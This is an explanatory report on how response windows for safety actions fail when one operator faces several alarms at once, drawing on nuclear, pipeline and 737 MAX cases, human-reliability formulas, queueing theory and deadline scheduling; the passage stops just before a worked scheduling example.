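# How time-bounded response rules fail when operators face overlapping alarms

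## What a response window is

A *response window* is the time within which a person must complete a safety action after a defined starting event, such as an alarm. A pipeline controller may have ten minutes to shut a line whose readings he cannot explain, and the driver of an automated car may have a few seconds to take back control. Such windows exist in power stations, refineries, cockpits and gas control rooms, and more recently in the supervision of driverless taxis and AI software. Engineers and regulators usually set and test them for one alarm at a time. In a real emergency, one person may have to respond to several alarms at once, and a window that is long enough for one alarm may then be too short.

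This report uses "alarm" in the technical sense defined by the International Society of Automation (ISA) in its standard for alarm systems in process plants. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) reproduces the definition: an audible or visible signal to the operator of a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A signal that needs no response is therefore not an alarm. The definition doesn't specify how soon a "timely" response must come, so someone has to set a time limit, which is the response window.

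### One alarm from start to finish

Nuclear plants keep diesel generators for backup power. A diesel engine running under load could fail in three minutes without cooling water, according to *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (2007), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The other times in the following example are round numbers for illustration.

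The hazard begins at 0:00, when a valve closes by mistake and stops the cooling water, but nobody knows yet. At 0:20 the engine's temperature passes the alarm's setpoint, the value at which the alarm sounds. The operator notices the alarm at 0:30 and spends a minute confirming that the water has stopped and the sensor is not at fault. At 1:40 she decides to stop the engine to preserve it for later use. The engine has stopped by 2:20, before the response window closes at 3:00.

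*Time available* is the time from the first usable cue until the action can no longer prevent the harm. Here it is two minutes and forty seconds, because the operator had no usable cue for the first twenty seconds. *Time required* is the time a person needs to notice, diagnose, decide and act. Here it is two minutes, so the operator had forty seconds to spare.

The NRC puts the same comparison on a timeline with four marks. T0 is the first indication of a fire, T1 the end of diagnosis, T2 the end of the action, and T3 the end of the time in which the crew can still secure a safe shutdown. The crew has enough time if T2 + margin ≤ T3, where the margin covers whatever a rehearsal could not reproduce. A fire may grow unseen before T0, but the crew cannot use that time. T3 can be well before any damage occurs, because pumps and valves need time to take effect. In a simulation study of a pressurized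 water reactor, for example, the NRC looked for the latest time at which an operator could act and still satisfy the safety criteria.

The time required varies from crew to crew, and the time available varies from fault to fault. The NRC's fire guide therefore distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible. The NRC has also funded work on estimating the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, which is more useful to know than whether a typical operator is fast enough.

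Descriptions of what the operator does during the response window differ mainly in how many stages they list. Human Reliability's *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response* lists four: identify the signal, diagnose its cause, choose a response, and carry it out. Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* adds a fifth, watching the process afterwards to check that the action worked. This stage takes time and is easy to forget. It also matters which event counts as the response. In the international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), to "acknowledge" an alarm is only to confirm that one has recognized it. Acknowledging the diesel alarm at 0:31 therefore does not stop the engine from heating.

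*Handling time* is how long one alarm occupies the operator, whether the alarm is true or false. If another alarm had occupied the operator for the first minute, the diesel would have stopped at 3:20, twenty seconds after it was due to fail, even though she would have worked just as fast.

### Physical, procedural and administrative windows

The diesel's window is physical, because the harm occurs when the time runs out. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is another example. Its anti-stall software, MCAS, could activate when it should not, and the pilots then had to work out what was happening and counter it. CBS News reported that Boeing assumed a pilot could respond in about four seconds, although in 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings Boeing 737 MAX*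 (2020) accordingly put the window at ten seconds or less. The evidence for that figure is thin in one respect, because the test shows only that this pilot's time was too long. The true limit may have been much shorter.

A procedural window comes from a rule that orders an action within a set time. The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) published one on 8 April 2022 in *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards*. Operators of certain new or entirely replaced pipelines must close the valves on either side of a rupture as soon as practicable, and at most 30 minutes after identifying it. PHMSA's *Valve Rule Fact Sheet* says operators took 95 minutes to respond in one earlier accident and 18 hours in another. The 30-minute limit does not mark a physical change in the pipe. Escaping gas can kill in the first minute,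 while a small spill in an empty field may do little damage in an hour, so an operator can meet the limit and still be too late, or exceed it with little harm.

An administrative window closes when a report is due. The US Department of Energy (DOE) sets a limit of 15 or 30 minutes for notifying state, tribal and local officials and its own emergency centres of a declared emergency. It had to clarify in guidance, *Time Requirement for Follow-up Emergency Notifications* (8 August 2008), that the limit applied to the first notice and not to later updates. Commercial nuclear plants have a series of such windows. The NRC allows staff 15 minutes to classify an event and declare an emergency, then 15 minutes from the declaration to notify states and counties, and at most an hour from the declaration to notify the NRC itself. A late telephone call damages no equipment, but the officials who receive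 it have the authority to start protecting the public, so an administrative window can stand in for a physical deadline that somebody else faces.

### The four parts of a rule

Every time-bounded response rule has four parts, any of which can cause it to fail: the event that starts the clock, the length of time, the person responsible, and the *default at expiry*, which is what the system does if nobody has responded when the window closes.

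The starting event causes the most trouble. PHMSA's 30 minutes run from "rupture identification", but a controller sees the pressure fall before concluding that the pipe has burst, and the wording sets no limit on the time between the two. A controller who needs forty minutes to be sure could close the valves seventy minutes after the first cue and still comply. Yet one passage of the Code of Federal Regulations refers both to closure within 30 minutes "following rupture identification" and to a 30-minute closure time "following a notification of potential rupture". The Louisiana Administrative Code, which copies the federal section, requires the operator to identify the rupture within 30 minutes of rupture identification, which is circular. In PHMSA's *Valve Installation & Rupture Detection Standards* (2022), a slide presentation from the same month as the rule, the 30 minutes seem to begin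 when the operator observes or hears of a release. If so, a controller who needs forty minutes to be sure would miss the window before starting to close the valves.

PHMSA initially proposed to define a rupture chiefly by numbers, as an unplanned change in flow or loss of pressure of 10 percent or more within 15 minutes. In joint industry comments, GPA Midstream (2020) asked the agency to let operators set their own criteria. This has some merit because flow and pressure also change in normal operation, so a fixed trigger would sometimes be wrong. But operators that set their own criteria also decide when their response window starts.

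The nuclear declaration rule has the same weakness in a milder form. In the NRC's description, staff have 15 minutes "from having indications" of an event. A document for the Arkansas Nuclear One plant counts the 15 minutes from when the conditions are present "and have been recognized". If an indicator lights up while everyone is looking elsewhere, the 15 minutes start under the NRC's description but not under the plant document's.

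The length of a response window is usually a number, but that number may come with a vaguer limit. "As soon as practicable, not to exceed 30 minutes" sets both a soft limit and a hard one, and an inspector can easily check only the hard one.

Unclear responsibility was the weak point when a gas pipeline owned by the utility PG&E burst in San Bruno, California, in 2010. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Pipeline Accident Report* criticized PG&E for having no command structure that clearly assigned "a single point of leadership" and gave the control-room staff specific duties. When everyone in a control room shares a deadline, each person can reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it.

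The San Bruno line had neither automatic nor remotely controlled shutoff valves, so the default was that gas kept flowing until workers closed the valves (NTSB, 2011). The newer rule permits two different defaults, because a "rupture-mitigation valve" may be either automatic or remotely controlled (Lee, 2023). An automatic valve can close before the controller has decided what to do, while a remotely controlled one stays open until the controller sends the command.

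The question of what happens when nobody responds in time also arises wherever automation hands a decision to a person. A *takeover request* is a signal from an automated vehicle that its driver must resume control within a set time. If the driver does nothing, the car might brake to a stop or carry on. In *remote assistance*, staff at a distance answer questions from driverless vehicles without steering them. A vehicle that gets no answer may stay where it stopped, even in a live traffic lane. An *approval prompt* is a request for a person's permission from a software agent, which is a program that carries out tasks by itself. An agent that waits when nobody replies follows a different rule from one that goes ahead, even if both allow the same number of seconds.

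### When several alarms are open at once

*Overlapping alarms* are two or more alarms that the same person must respond to and whose response windows are open at the same time. If each alarm allows two hours for a response, an operator who receives two of them an hour apart has overlapping alarms. Alarms that go to different people don't overlap, even if they sound in the same second.

An *alarm flood* is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. OPC Foundation's *AlarmFlood*, an entry in an industrial data standard, defines it similarly and leaves the threshold to other standards, which often count alarms per ten minutes. A flood and an overlap usually occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, a burst of messages that require no response is a flood without any deadlines.

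*Nonactionable alarms* are alarms that need no action, either because they are false or because the condition does not matter. Under ISA's definition of an alarm they should not exist, but they are common enough that ISA lists them among the possible causes of excessive alarm rates, which have averaged more than 1,000 an hour in reported cases. A nonactionable alarm has no response window of its own, but the time an operator spends handling it comes out of another alarm's window.

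The 737 MAX illustrates the problem with calculating a response window without accounting for the crew's other alarms. According to Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House inquiry, the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded after the first of the type's two crashes that 99 out of 100 crews would react successfully within ten seconds to a "cacophony" of alarms and alerts (AIN, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019). He called this assumption "tragically wrong". DeFazio was a critic speaking after the second crash, but his objection does not depend on hindsight, because the ten seconds must cover finding the alarm that matters as well as responding to it.

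A *human supervisor* is a person responsible for watching an AI system and intervening when needed. The supervisor may never see a control panel, and the alarm may be a line of text asking for permission. If the supervisor has to respond to several systems, or to one that asks often, the response windows can overlap in the same way.

### Three ways to miss a window

The simplest way to miss a response window is not to notice that a response is needed, and a longer window does not help with that. Before the Pryor Trust gas well blew out and burned in Oklahoma in 2018, both the day driller and the night driller had switched off the entire alarm system, and the crew missed the signs of gas entering the well. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report from the international association of oil and gas producers (IOGP), suggests they switched it off because of the numerous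 non-critical alarms it would have produced, including in the 14 hours before the blowout. Leaving it on might not have saved the well, since US investigators concluded that most of those alarms would not have warned of the danger under way.

At San Bruno, people both noticed the rupture and acted on it too late. The NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) puts the rupture at about 6:11 p.m. According to California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, PG&E sent a crew to isolate the pipe at 6:45, and the crew closed the nearest upstream valve at about 7:20 and the nearest downstream valve at about 7:40. The NTSB's total of 95 minutes is slightly longer than those times imply. On either count, more than half an hour passed before the crew set out, so faster work at the valves would have shortened the delay only partly. Eight people died.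 PHMSA's 30-minute rule did not yet exist, and the NTSB judged the response "excessively long" based on the damage the fire did in the meantime.

The remaining way to fail is to act in time on the wrong alarm. Suppose the operator in the diesel example first attends to a tank level that would have been harmless for another half hour. She corrects it in two minutes, and the engine fails. The alarm log shows a quick response to the tank alarm, which anyone who judges the control room by its average response time will count as a success. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant comes close to this. Alarms arrived faster than the operators could respond, and the display did not set the critical ones apart. The operators did respond, but for several hours they believed the cooling system was working while coolant escaped through a relief valve that had failed to close. Their mistake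 was more about the state of the whole plant than about which alarm to answer, and answering those alarms faster would not have corrected it.

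## How windows are set, and why they are tested one alarm at a time

Engineers set a response window with a time budget, in which the margin is the time available minus the time required. In the diesel example, the margin was forty seconds. Engineers calculate or simulate the time available from the behaviour of the equipment. They find the time required by watching crews perform the action, asking experienced operators for an estimate, or taking a figure from a standard. The time required is usually less certain because people vary more than equipment does. It also depends on what else the crew has to do during the trial, and crews usually have nothing else to do when a trial covers only one action.

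### Time margins in nuclear power

The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 applies the budget at the design stage. A designer may rely on the crew for an action the plant needs to get through an accident safely only if the accident leaves them at least a minimum time to do it. Otherwise, the designer must make the action automatic. Earlier editions calculate this minimum by adding the time for diagnosing the event to the time for working the controls, which increases with the number of controls. Suppose, with invented figures, that the designer allows ten minutes for diagnosis and one minute for each of three switches, or thirteen minutes in total. If the reactor needs water within twelve minutes, the plant must have an automatic valve, even if a good crew could do the job in five.

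In NUREG-1852, the NRC's fire guide, the analyst adds a margin to the time a crew takes in rehearsal, to allow for smoke, stuck doors and slower crews. An expert panel that advised the NRC favoured a margin as long as the rehearsal itself, so a crew that needs twelve minutes in rehearsal should have about twenty-four in a real fire. The extra twelve minutes could also absorb a second alarm, but they are already set aside for delays such as smoke, so a crew that faces both has to take both delays out of the same margin.

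Nuclear crews also practise on full-scale simulators, where one fault sets off all the alarms it would set off in the plant, so times measured there include some competition between alarms. But analysts still budget time for each action separately, with its own available time and margin, so they can approve two actions without noticing that both need the same operator at the same moment.

### Risk credit in process plants

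Refineries and chemical plants turn the budget into a probability using layer of protection analysis. Their engineers estimate how often a fault will occur, then divide by a factor for each safeguard that could keep it from causing harm. An operator's response to an alarm can count as one of these safeguards. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (Center for Chemical Process Safety, 2001) sets out the usual factor of ten for that response, which means the engineers expect the operator to fail at most once in ten alarms. If a reactor's cooling fails once in ten years and the alarm response is the only safeguard, they expect an accident once in a hundred years.

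To earn the credit, the alarm must be independent of the equipment whose failure it reports, and the operator must have a defined action and enough time to take it. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a paper for chemical engineers, identifies the operator as the main limit on a safety alarm's effectiveness. According to the paper, the required actions did not go as planned or came too late in a disproportionate share of process safety incidents. Incidents are a biased sample, because successful responses leave no incident to count, but they are still a reason to doubt a credit that nobody has checked against timed trials.

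Engineers also calculate the credit for one scenario at a time. A power failure that stops three pumps may appear in three calculations, and in each the same operator has only one alarm to handle and the full window to respond. Analysts normally avoid counting one operator twice within a scenario, because safeguards that rely on the same person can fail together, but that rule does not cover separate calculations like these.

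### The chance of missing a window

How often crews will miss the window depends on how widely their response times vary, not just on the margin in minutes. Analysts often assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows the normal bell curve. It suits response times because they cannot fall below zero and a few crews take far longer than the rest. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, used this distribution in its HCR/ORE method, which drew on timed simulator trials with nuclear crews.

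A crew misses the window if its response time is longer than t, the length of the window. Taking logarithms, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the chance of a miss:

P(miss) = 1 − Φ((ln t − ln m)/σ)

Here m is the median response time, σ is the spread of the logarithms, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

As an illustration, suppose the window is 10 minutes, the median response time is 4 minutes and σ is 0.5. The logarithms of the window and the median differ by 0.92, or 1.83 standard deviations, so crews miss about 3% of windows. If other alarms double the median to 8 minutes, the difference falls to 0.45 standard deviations and crews miss about 33%. The typical crew still finishes two minutes early, so a test based only on the typical crew would pass.

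For a process plant, a miss rate of 33% supports a risk credit of three, where the engineers may have claimed ten. The credit of ten fails well before the median response time doubles. With σ = 0.5, it requires a median of no more than about 5.3 minutes, so it fails if other alarms slow the typical crew by a third.

The result is sensitive to assumptions that an analyst may not be able to check:

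| Assumption, for a 10-minute window | Windows missed |
|---|---|
| Median 4 minutes, σ = 0.5 | 3% |
| Median 4 minutes, σ = 0.8 | 13% |
| Median 4 minutes, σ = 0.5, with a time available that varies equally widely around 10 minutes | 10% |
| Median 4 minutes, σ = 0.5, after a fixed wait of 4 minutes | 21% |
| Median 8 minutes, σ = 0.5 | 33% |

The last two rows have the same median, 8 minutes from alarm to response, but more crews miss the window when every crew's time doubles, because doubling delays the slow crews most. A fixed wait, as when the operator must first finish with another alarm, delays every crew equally. An analyst cannot choose between the rows knowing only that other alarms slow crews down, and measurements of crews on single alarms provide no basis for assuming a median of 8 minutes instead of 6 or 12.

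The formula also leaves out crews that never respond correctly. An operator who misses the alarm, or who corrects a tank level while the diesel overheats, has no response time to place on the curve, so the analyst has to add a separate probability for such errors. The formula does not link one alarm to another either. If two alarms each have a 3% chance of being missed, multiplying the chances gives about one double miss in a thousand. That estimate is too low if one overloaded operator has to respond to both.

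### How SPAR-H penalizes short time

Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H for the NRC as a simpler way to estimate human error, and published it in 2005. The analyst starts with an error rate of 1 in 100 for a diagnosis, or 1 in 1,000 for an action, and multiplies it by eight factors, one of which is the available time. For a diagnosis, inadequate time makes failure certain. Barely adequate time, about two-thirds of what the task normally needs, multiplies the error rate by ten, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Ample extra time lowers the rate to a tenth or a hundredth of its starting value.

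Several alarms at once enter through another factor. The method lists instruments that alarm unexpectedly and simultaneously as an example of high stress, which doubles the error rate. A highly complex diagnosis multiplies it by five. An analyst who chooses barely adequate time, high stress and high complexity has a combined multiplier of 100, which would turn 1 in 100 into certain failure. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors:

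0.01 × 100 / (0.01 × 99 + 1) ≈ 0.50

The crew then fails about half the time. SPAR-H does account for several alarms making a diagnosis harder, but its stress factor is two whether the operator faces five alarms or fifty. Before choosing a level for the available time, the analyst still has to work out how much time the other alarms will take. Otherwise, the analysis counts the whole window as available.

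### The response Boeing assumed for the 737 MAX

For the 737 MAX, for example, Boeing assumed a response time of about four seconds, and that figure passed through the safety assessment. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed MCAS and what the company left out.

MCAS read the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, from one of two sensors. If the angle passed a threshold in manual flight with the flaps retracted, the system moved the stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds. A pilot who countered it correctly soon had to do it again, unless the crew disconnected the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches.

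Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines how strict the design requirements are. Boeing chose it on the assumption that pilots would readily recognize the movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately retrim to relieve the force on the controls and would follow procedures they had memorized. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

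The figure of four seconds appears to come from guidance for test flights. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a review of the inquiries into the aircraft by a General Aviation Manufacturers Association working group, explains that the FAA's guidance gives test pilots one second to recognize a malfunction and one to three seconds to react. Manufacturers seem to have adopted the sum as a design assumption for airline pilots. But unlike test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming, airline pilots on an ordinary flight don't expect one. An international panel of aviation authorities identified no studies that supported the guidance, but cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Boeing's assumption was therefore weak even for a single alarm.

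To test the hazard, Boeing moved the stabilizer in an engineering simulator at the same rate and for the same duration as MCAS would have. The pilots could notice the trim wheel turning, the control column taking more force, and the instruments showing the nose moving down. Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying the response to the movement regardless of its cause. It therefore did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, and the pilots did not get the other alerts that such a fault sets off. These included a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

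Three airline crews later faced that fault and all those alerts together. The first flew a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018, with the left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker ran for the entire flight. The crew countered several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain cut out the motor with the cutout switches, turned them back to normal, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the motor out again. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer, and landed using manual trim.

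A different crew flew the same aircraft next, on 29 October. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew countered it. They later extended the flaps for almost two minutes and retracted them again. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew only partly countered the last few activations, and all 189 people on board died.

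On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew had the same alerts and a master caution, a general signal that something needs attention. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it about three seconds after it stopped. After the next activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

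The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect the pilots' response. None of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. When the NTSB (2019) announced its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse the crews' actions. The agency left that analysis to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. The three flights also cannot show by how many seconds the extra alerts delayed the crews, because no crew faced MCAS without them. All three crews at least partly countered the first activation, which suggests that the harder task was to recognize the repeated movements as a runaway stabilizer while other alerts called for different checklists.

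The FAA already had a rule on simultaneous alerts. It required crew alerts to be easy to detect and understand, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". But its guidance let manufacturers assume a correct response without clear direction on how to take multiple alerts into account. The NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16. It asked the agency to:

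1. require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate and correct response to unwanted control movements, considering every alert that might appear, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary;
2. require the same of manufacturers of all other US-certified transport aircraft;
3. notify foreign regulators of that wider reassessment and encourage them to consider it;
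4. develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to serious failures;
5. build those methods into its regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions it already permits;
6. develop design standards for diagnostic tools that present failures to pilots clearly and in order of priority;
7. require such tools on transport aircraft.

In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate that Indonesia's investigators had repeated all seven in their final report.

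### What the FAA and Congress changed

The FAA first changed the procedure. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, it issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash followed four months later. In November 2020, the FAA approved changes to the aircraft and to pilot training, which allowed US airlines to resume flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

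In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One provision, now in the U.S. Code under *Pilot training requirements*, bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about pilots' response times. The manufacturer must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and account for the scientific consensus. The ban takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations that follow from an expert review. Congress told the reviewers to examine response times for failures that trigger "multiple, and possibly conflicting, warnings and alerts", which Boeing's simulator tests had left out.

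Another provision required new transport aircraft to have alerting systems that help crews prioritize their actions. It would have applied to two unfinished versions of the 737 MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which had older systems. Boeing wanted all MAX cockpits to be alike. AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications* reported that Congress let the FAA certify both versions without the full update but ordered changes across the MAX fleet. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) lists these changes as an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. Better sensing should make false alerts rarer, and the shut-off would let a crew silence a stick shaker like the one that ran throughout the first Lion Air flight, but neither change ranks the remaining alerts.

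The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew alerting. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), which calls the MAX 10 the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 Act. That description needs qualifying because of the exemption from the alerting rule. The MAX 10's approval also triggered deadlines for the rest of the fleet. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* says newly certificated aircraft need the changes from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029.

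Changes to the tests have come more slowly. In 2023 GAMA found no guidance on how to validate assumptions about pilots' behaviour in these assessments, and recommended testing them "in isolation and in combination" with other cockpit systems. Its working group published a method for predicting crew errors in December 2024 and a guide to choosing representative test pilots a year later. In an October 2024 report to the FAA, the agency's human factors advisers called for urgent research into how alerting systems should direct a crew's attention, and warned that the work might take several years (FAA, 2024). Broderick reports in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency set the end of 2025 as its target for new guidance on pilot reaction times.

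### Whether combinations can be tested

Boeing had a defensible reason for leaving the cause of the stabilizer's movement out of its simulator tests. A test of the movement alone applies to every fault that could produce it, while a test that begins with a bad sensor covers only that fault.

Testing every combination is also impossible. A control room with 100 different alarms has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, even without varying the order or the time between alarms. Half-hour simulator sessions for the pairs alone would occupy a crew for 2,475 hours, which is more than a working year, and one session per pair would be too few to reliably estimate a miss rate of a few percent. Single-alarm tests take far less time, and their failures are easy to interpret, because if a crew cannot meet a window with nothing else to do, the window is too short.

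However, one fault often sets off a predictable group of alarms. On the 737 MAX, a single false angle-of-attack reading triggered the stick shaker, the airspeed and altitude messages, and MCAS. An engineer could have listed those effects by tracing where the sensor's signal went. The NTSB noted that in highly integrated aircraft, when one system fails, each system connected to it may raise its own alert. If engineers test these groups, the number of tests depends on the number of faults. If 40 credible faults lay behind the 100 alarms, one session for each would take 20 hours. Engineers could also concentrate on the faults that matter most, since GAMA recommends more thorough validation where the pilots' task is critical or the design is new and complex.

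Such a test has to start with the fault and run long enough for its effects to appear. On the accident flights, the stick shaker started around takeoff, but MCAS activated only after the crew retracted the flaps. A simulator session that stopped once the pilots dealt with the first alert would have missed the hazard.

Tracing faults does not help with alarms that coincide by chance, such as a pump failure during an unrelated fire. There are too many such combinations to rehearse, so engineers have to estimate the risk from how often each alarm occurs and how long it keeps the operator busy.

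## How deadlines collide when one person must meet several

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a simple way to make that estimate. It treats the operator as a single server who deals with one alarm while the others wait. People can switch quickly between tasks, but Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that people solve complex problems only one at a time, so a series of such problems forms a queue. The model flatters a real operator because its server never tires or forgets an alarm, yet even this server misses deadlines that look easy to meet when each alarm is considered alone.

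### Six alarms at once

Suppose six alarms sound at the same moment, and each needs two minutes of the operator's time and has a ten-minute response window. The operator handles them one at a time and finishes at minutes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, so the fifth just meets its deadline and the sixth is two minutes late. Changing the order only changes which alarm is late, because the six take twelve minutes in total and all are due within ten. If the same alarms had sounded two minutes apart, the operator would have finished each one as the next began, with eight minutes to spare.

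If no other alarms sound that hour, the six keep the operator busy for only 20% of it. Buttazzo (2011), in *Handling Overload Conditions*, a textbook chapter on computers that must meet deadlines, points out that an average load like this takes no account of when the work is due. He measures the load at a given moment t by taking each deadline d in turn, adding up the remaining work due by then, and dividing by the time left:

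load at time t = the largest value of (work due by d) / (d − t)

The load for the six alarms is 12/10, or 1.2, and any load above 1 means the operator will miss at least one deadline. Buttazzo calls this a transient overload if the peak load exceeds 1 but the average does not. An operator can therefore be briefly overloaded during an hour that is mostly idle.

### Alarms that arrive at random

The simplest queue in the theory has alarms arriving independently at an average rate λ. The operator handles them in order of arrival at an average rate μ, and the handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The chance that an alarm takes longer than t, from sounding to completion, is then

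P(time > t) = exp(−(μ − λ)t)

The formula comes from averaging over the length of the queue. When a new alarm arrives, n others are ahead of it with probability (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, where ρ = λ/μ is the share of time the operator is busy. The time until the new alarm is cleared is the sum of those n handling times and its own. Averaging over n gives another exponential distribution, with the slower rate μ − λ instead of μ.

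With a mean handling time of two minutes, μ is 0.5 per minute. For a ten-minute window the formula gives:

| Alarms per ten minutes | Operator busy | Mean time to finish an alarm | Windows missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.5 minutes | 2% |
| 3 | 60% | 5 minutes | 14% |
| 4 | 80% | 10 minutes | 37% |

Going from three alarms per ten minutes to four adds more missed deadlines than going from one to three. At five, the operator has no slack and the queue has no stable length. Lengthening the response window helps less on a busy shift than on a quiet one. To finish 99% of alarms in time, the operator needs a window of about 12 minutes at one alarm per ten minutes, but 46 minutes at four.

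An operator who cannot keep up will eventually leave something undone. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) allows for this in its model of an operator whose software advises her when to rest, when to work normally or with extra care, and when to skip a task. Skipping tasks keeps the queue stable, but in a control room it means missing some response deadlines, which is acceptable only if someone has chosen the right ones to miss.

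The table overstates the problem in some ways. If every alarm took exactly two minutes, the mean wait before handling at four alarms per ten minutes would be four minutes instead of eight. The figures are also long-run averages, and a queue that starts empty can take hours to reach them. However, the formula assumes that the operator works at the same speed however busy she has been. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of such queues, describes a model by Savla and Frazzoli in which the time a task takes depends on how heavily the operator has been working when she receives it. Near saturation, a small increase in handling time greatly raises the miss rate. If the mean handling time rises by 10%, from 2 minutes to 2.2, the long-run miss rate at four alarms per ten minutes goes from 37% to 58%.

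### One cause, many alarms

The most doubtful assumption is that alarms arrive independently. A single fault can set off many at once, as the bad sensor did on the 737 MAX. According to Buttazzo, simultaneous unexpected events can also overload a computer system, even a properly designed one, and a defective sensor can produce a burst of spurious signals large enough to saturate the processor.

Alarms that arrive in bunches cause many more missed windows, even when the average rate stays the same. Suppose handling times are still exponential with a two-minute mean, and alarms still average one per ten minutes. The operator misses 2% of windows if alarms arrive independently, about 25% if they arrive six at a time once an hour, and about 58% if they arrive twelve at a time every two hours. A log that reports only the average alarm rate would be identical in all three cases.

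These figures may be too pessimistic because they allow a separate two minutes for each alarm in a group, and alarms with a common cause can have a common remedy. An operator who recognizes that all six alarms come from one failed power supply may deal with them in the time of one or two. But the common cause may not be clear from the alarms. On the first Lion Air flight, for example, the alerts led the crew through three different checklists.

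### What the right order can achieve

In the diesel example, the operator who corrected a tank level first lost the engine because she handled the alarms in the wrong order. The obvious remedy is to handle the alarm with the earliest deadline first. For alarms already waiting, this rule minimizes the greatest lateness.

Working in deadline order also shows whether the operator can meet every deadline. *A simple proof of the Moore-Hodgson Algorithm* (2021) gives the argument. Suppose the operator works in deadline order and the third alarm is the first to finish late. Then the first three alarms together need more time than there is before the third one's deadline, which is the latest of the three. Whatever order the operator handles them in, the last of the three to finish will be late. So if deadline order fails, every other order fails too.

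When there isn't time to meet every deadline, handling the earliest one first can make an operator miss more deadlines than necessary. Suppose five alarms each need two minutes and are due at minutes 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In deadline order, the operator finishes all five exactly on time. Now add an alarm that needs one minute and is due at minute 1. The operator handles it first, and the other five all finish a minute late. If the operator had left the extra alarm until last, only that alarm would have been late. Buttazzo calls this the domino effect, and cites experiments by Locke in which the performance of earliest-deadline-first scheduling fell quickly during overload.

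How bad five short delays are depends on how much harm a minute's delay does. Closing a pipeline valve a minute late still stops the gas, so five such delays may be better than one long one. When any delay means failure, as with stopping the diesel, the operator should aim to respond late to as few alarms as possible.

J. M. Moore published an algorithm for minimizing the number of late jobs in 1968 and credited the version now in use to T. E. Hodgson. The scheduler works through the jobs in deadline order. When a job would finish late, the scheduler removes the longest job scheduled so far, counting the late one, and continues. At least one of those jobs had to be late anyway, and removing the longest frees the most time for the rest. The removed jobs go to the end of the schedule.

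Moore's own example has eight jobs. If they are alarms and his units are minutes, the two rules compare as follows:

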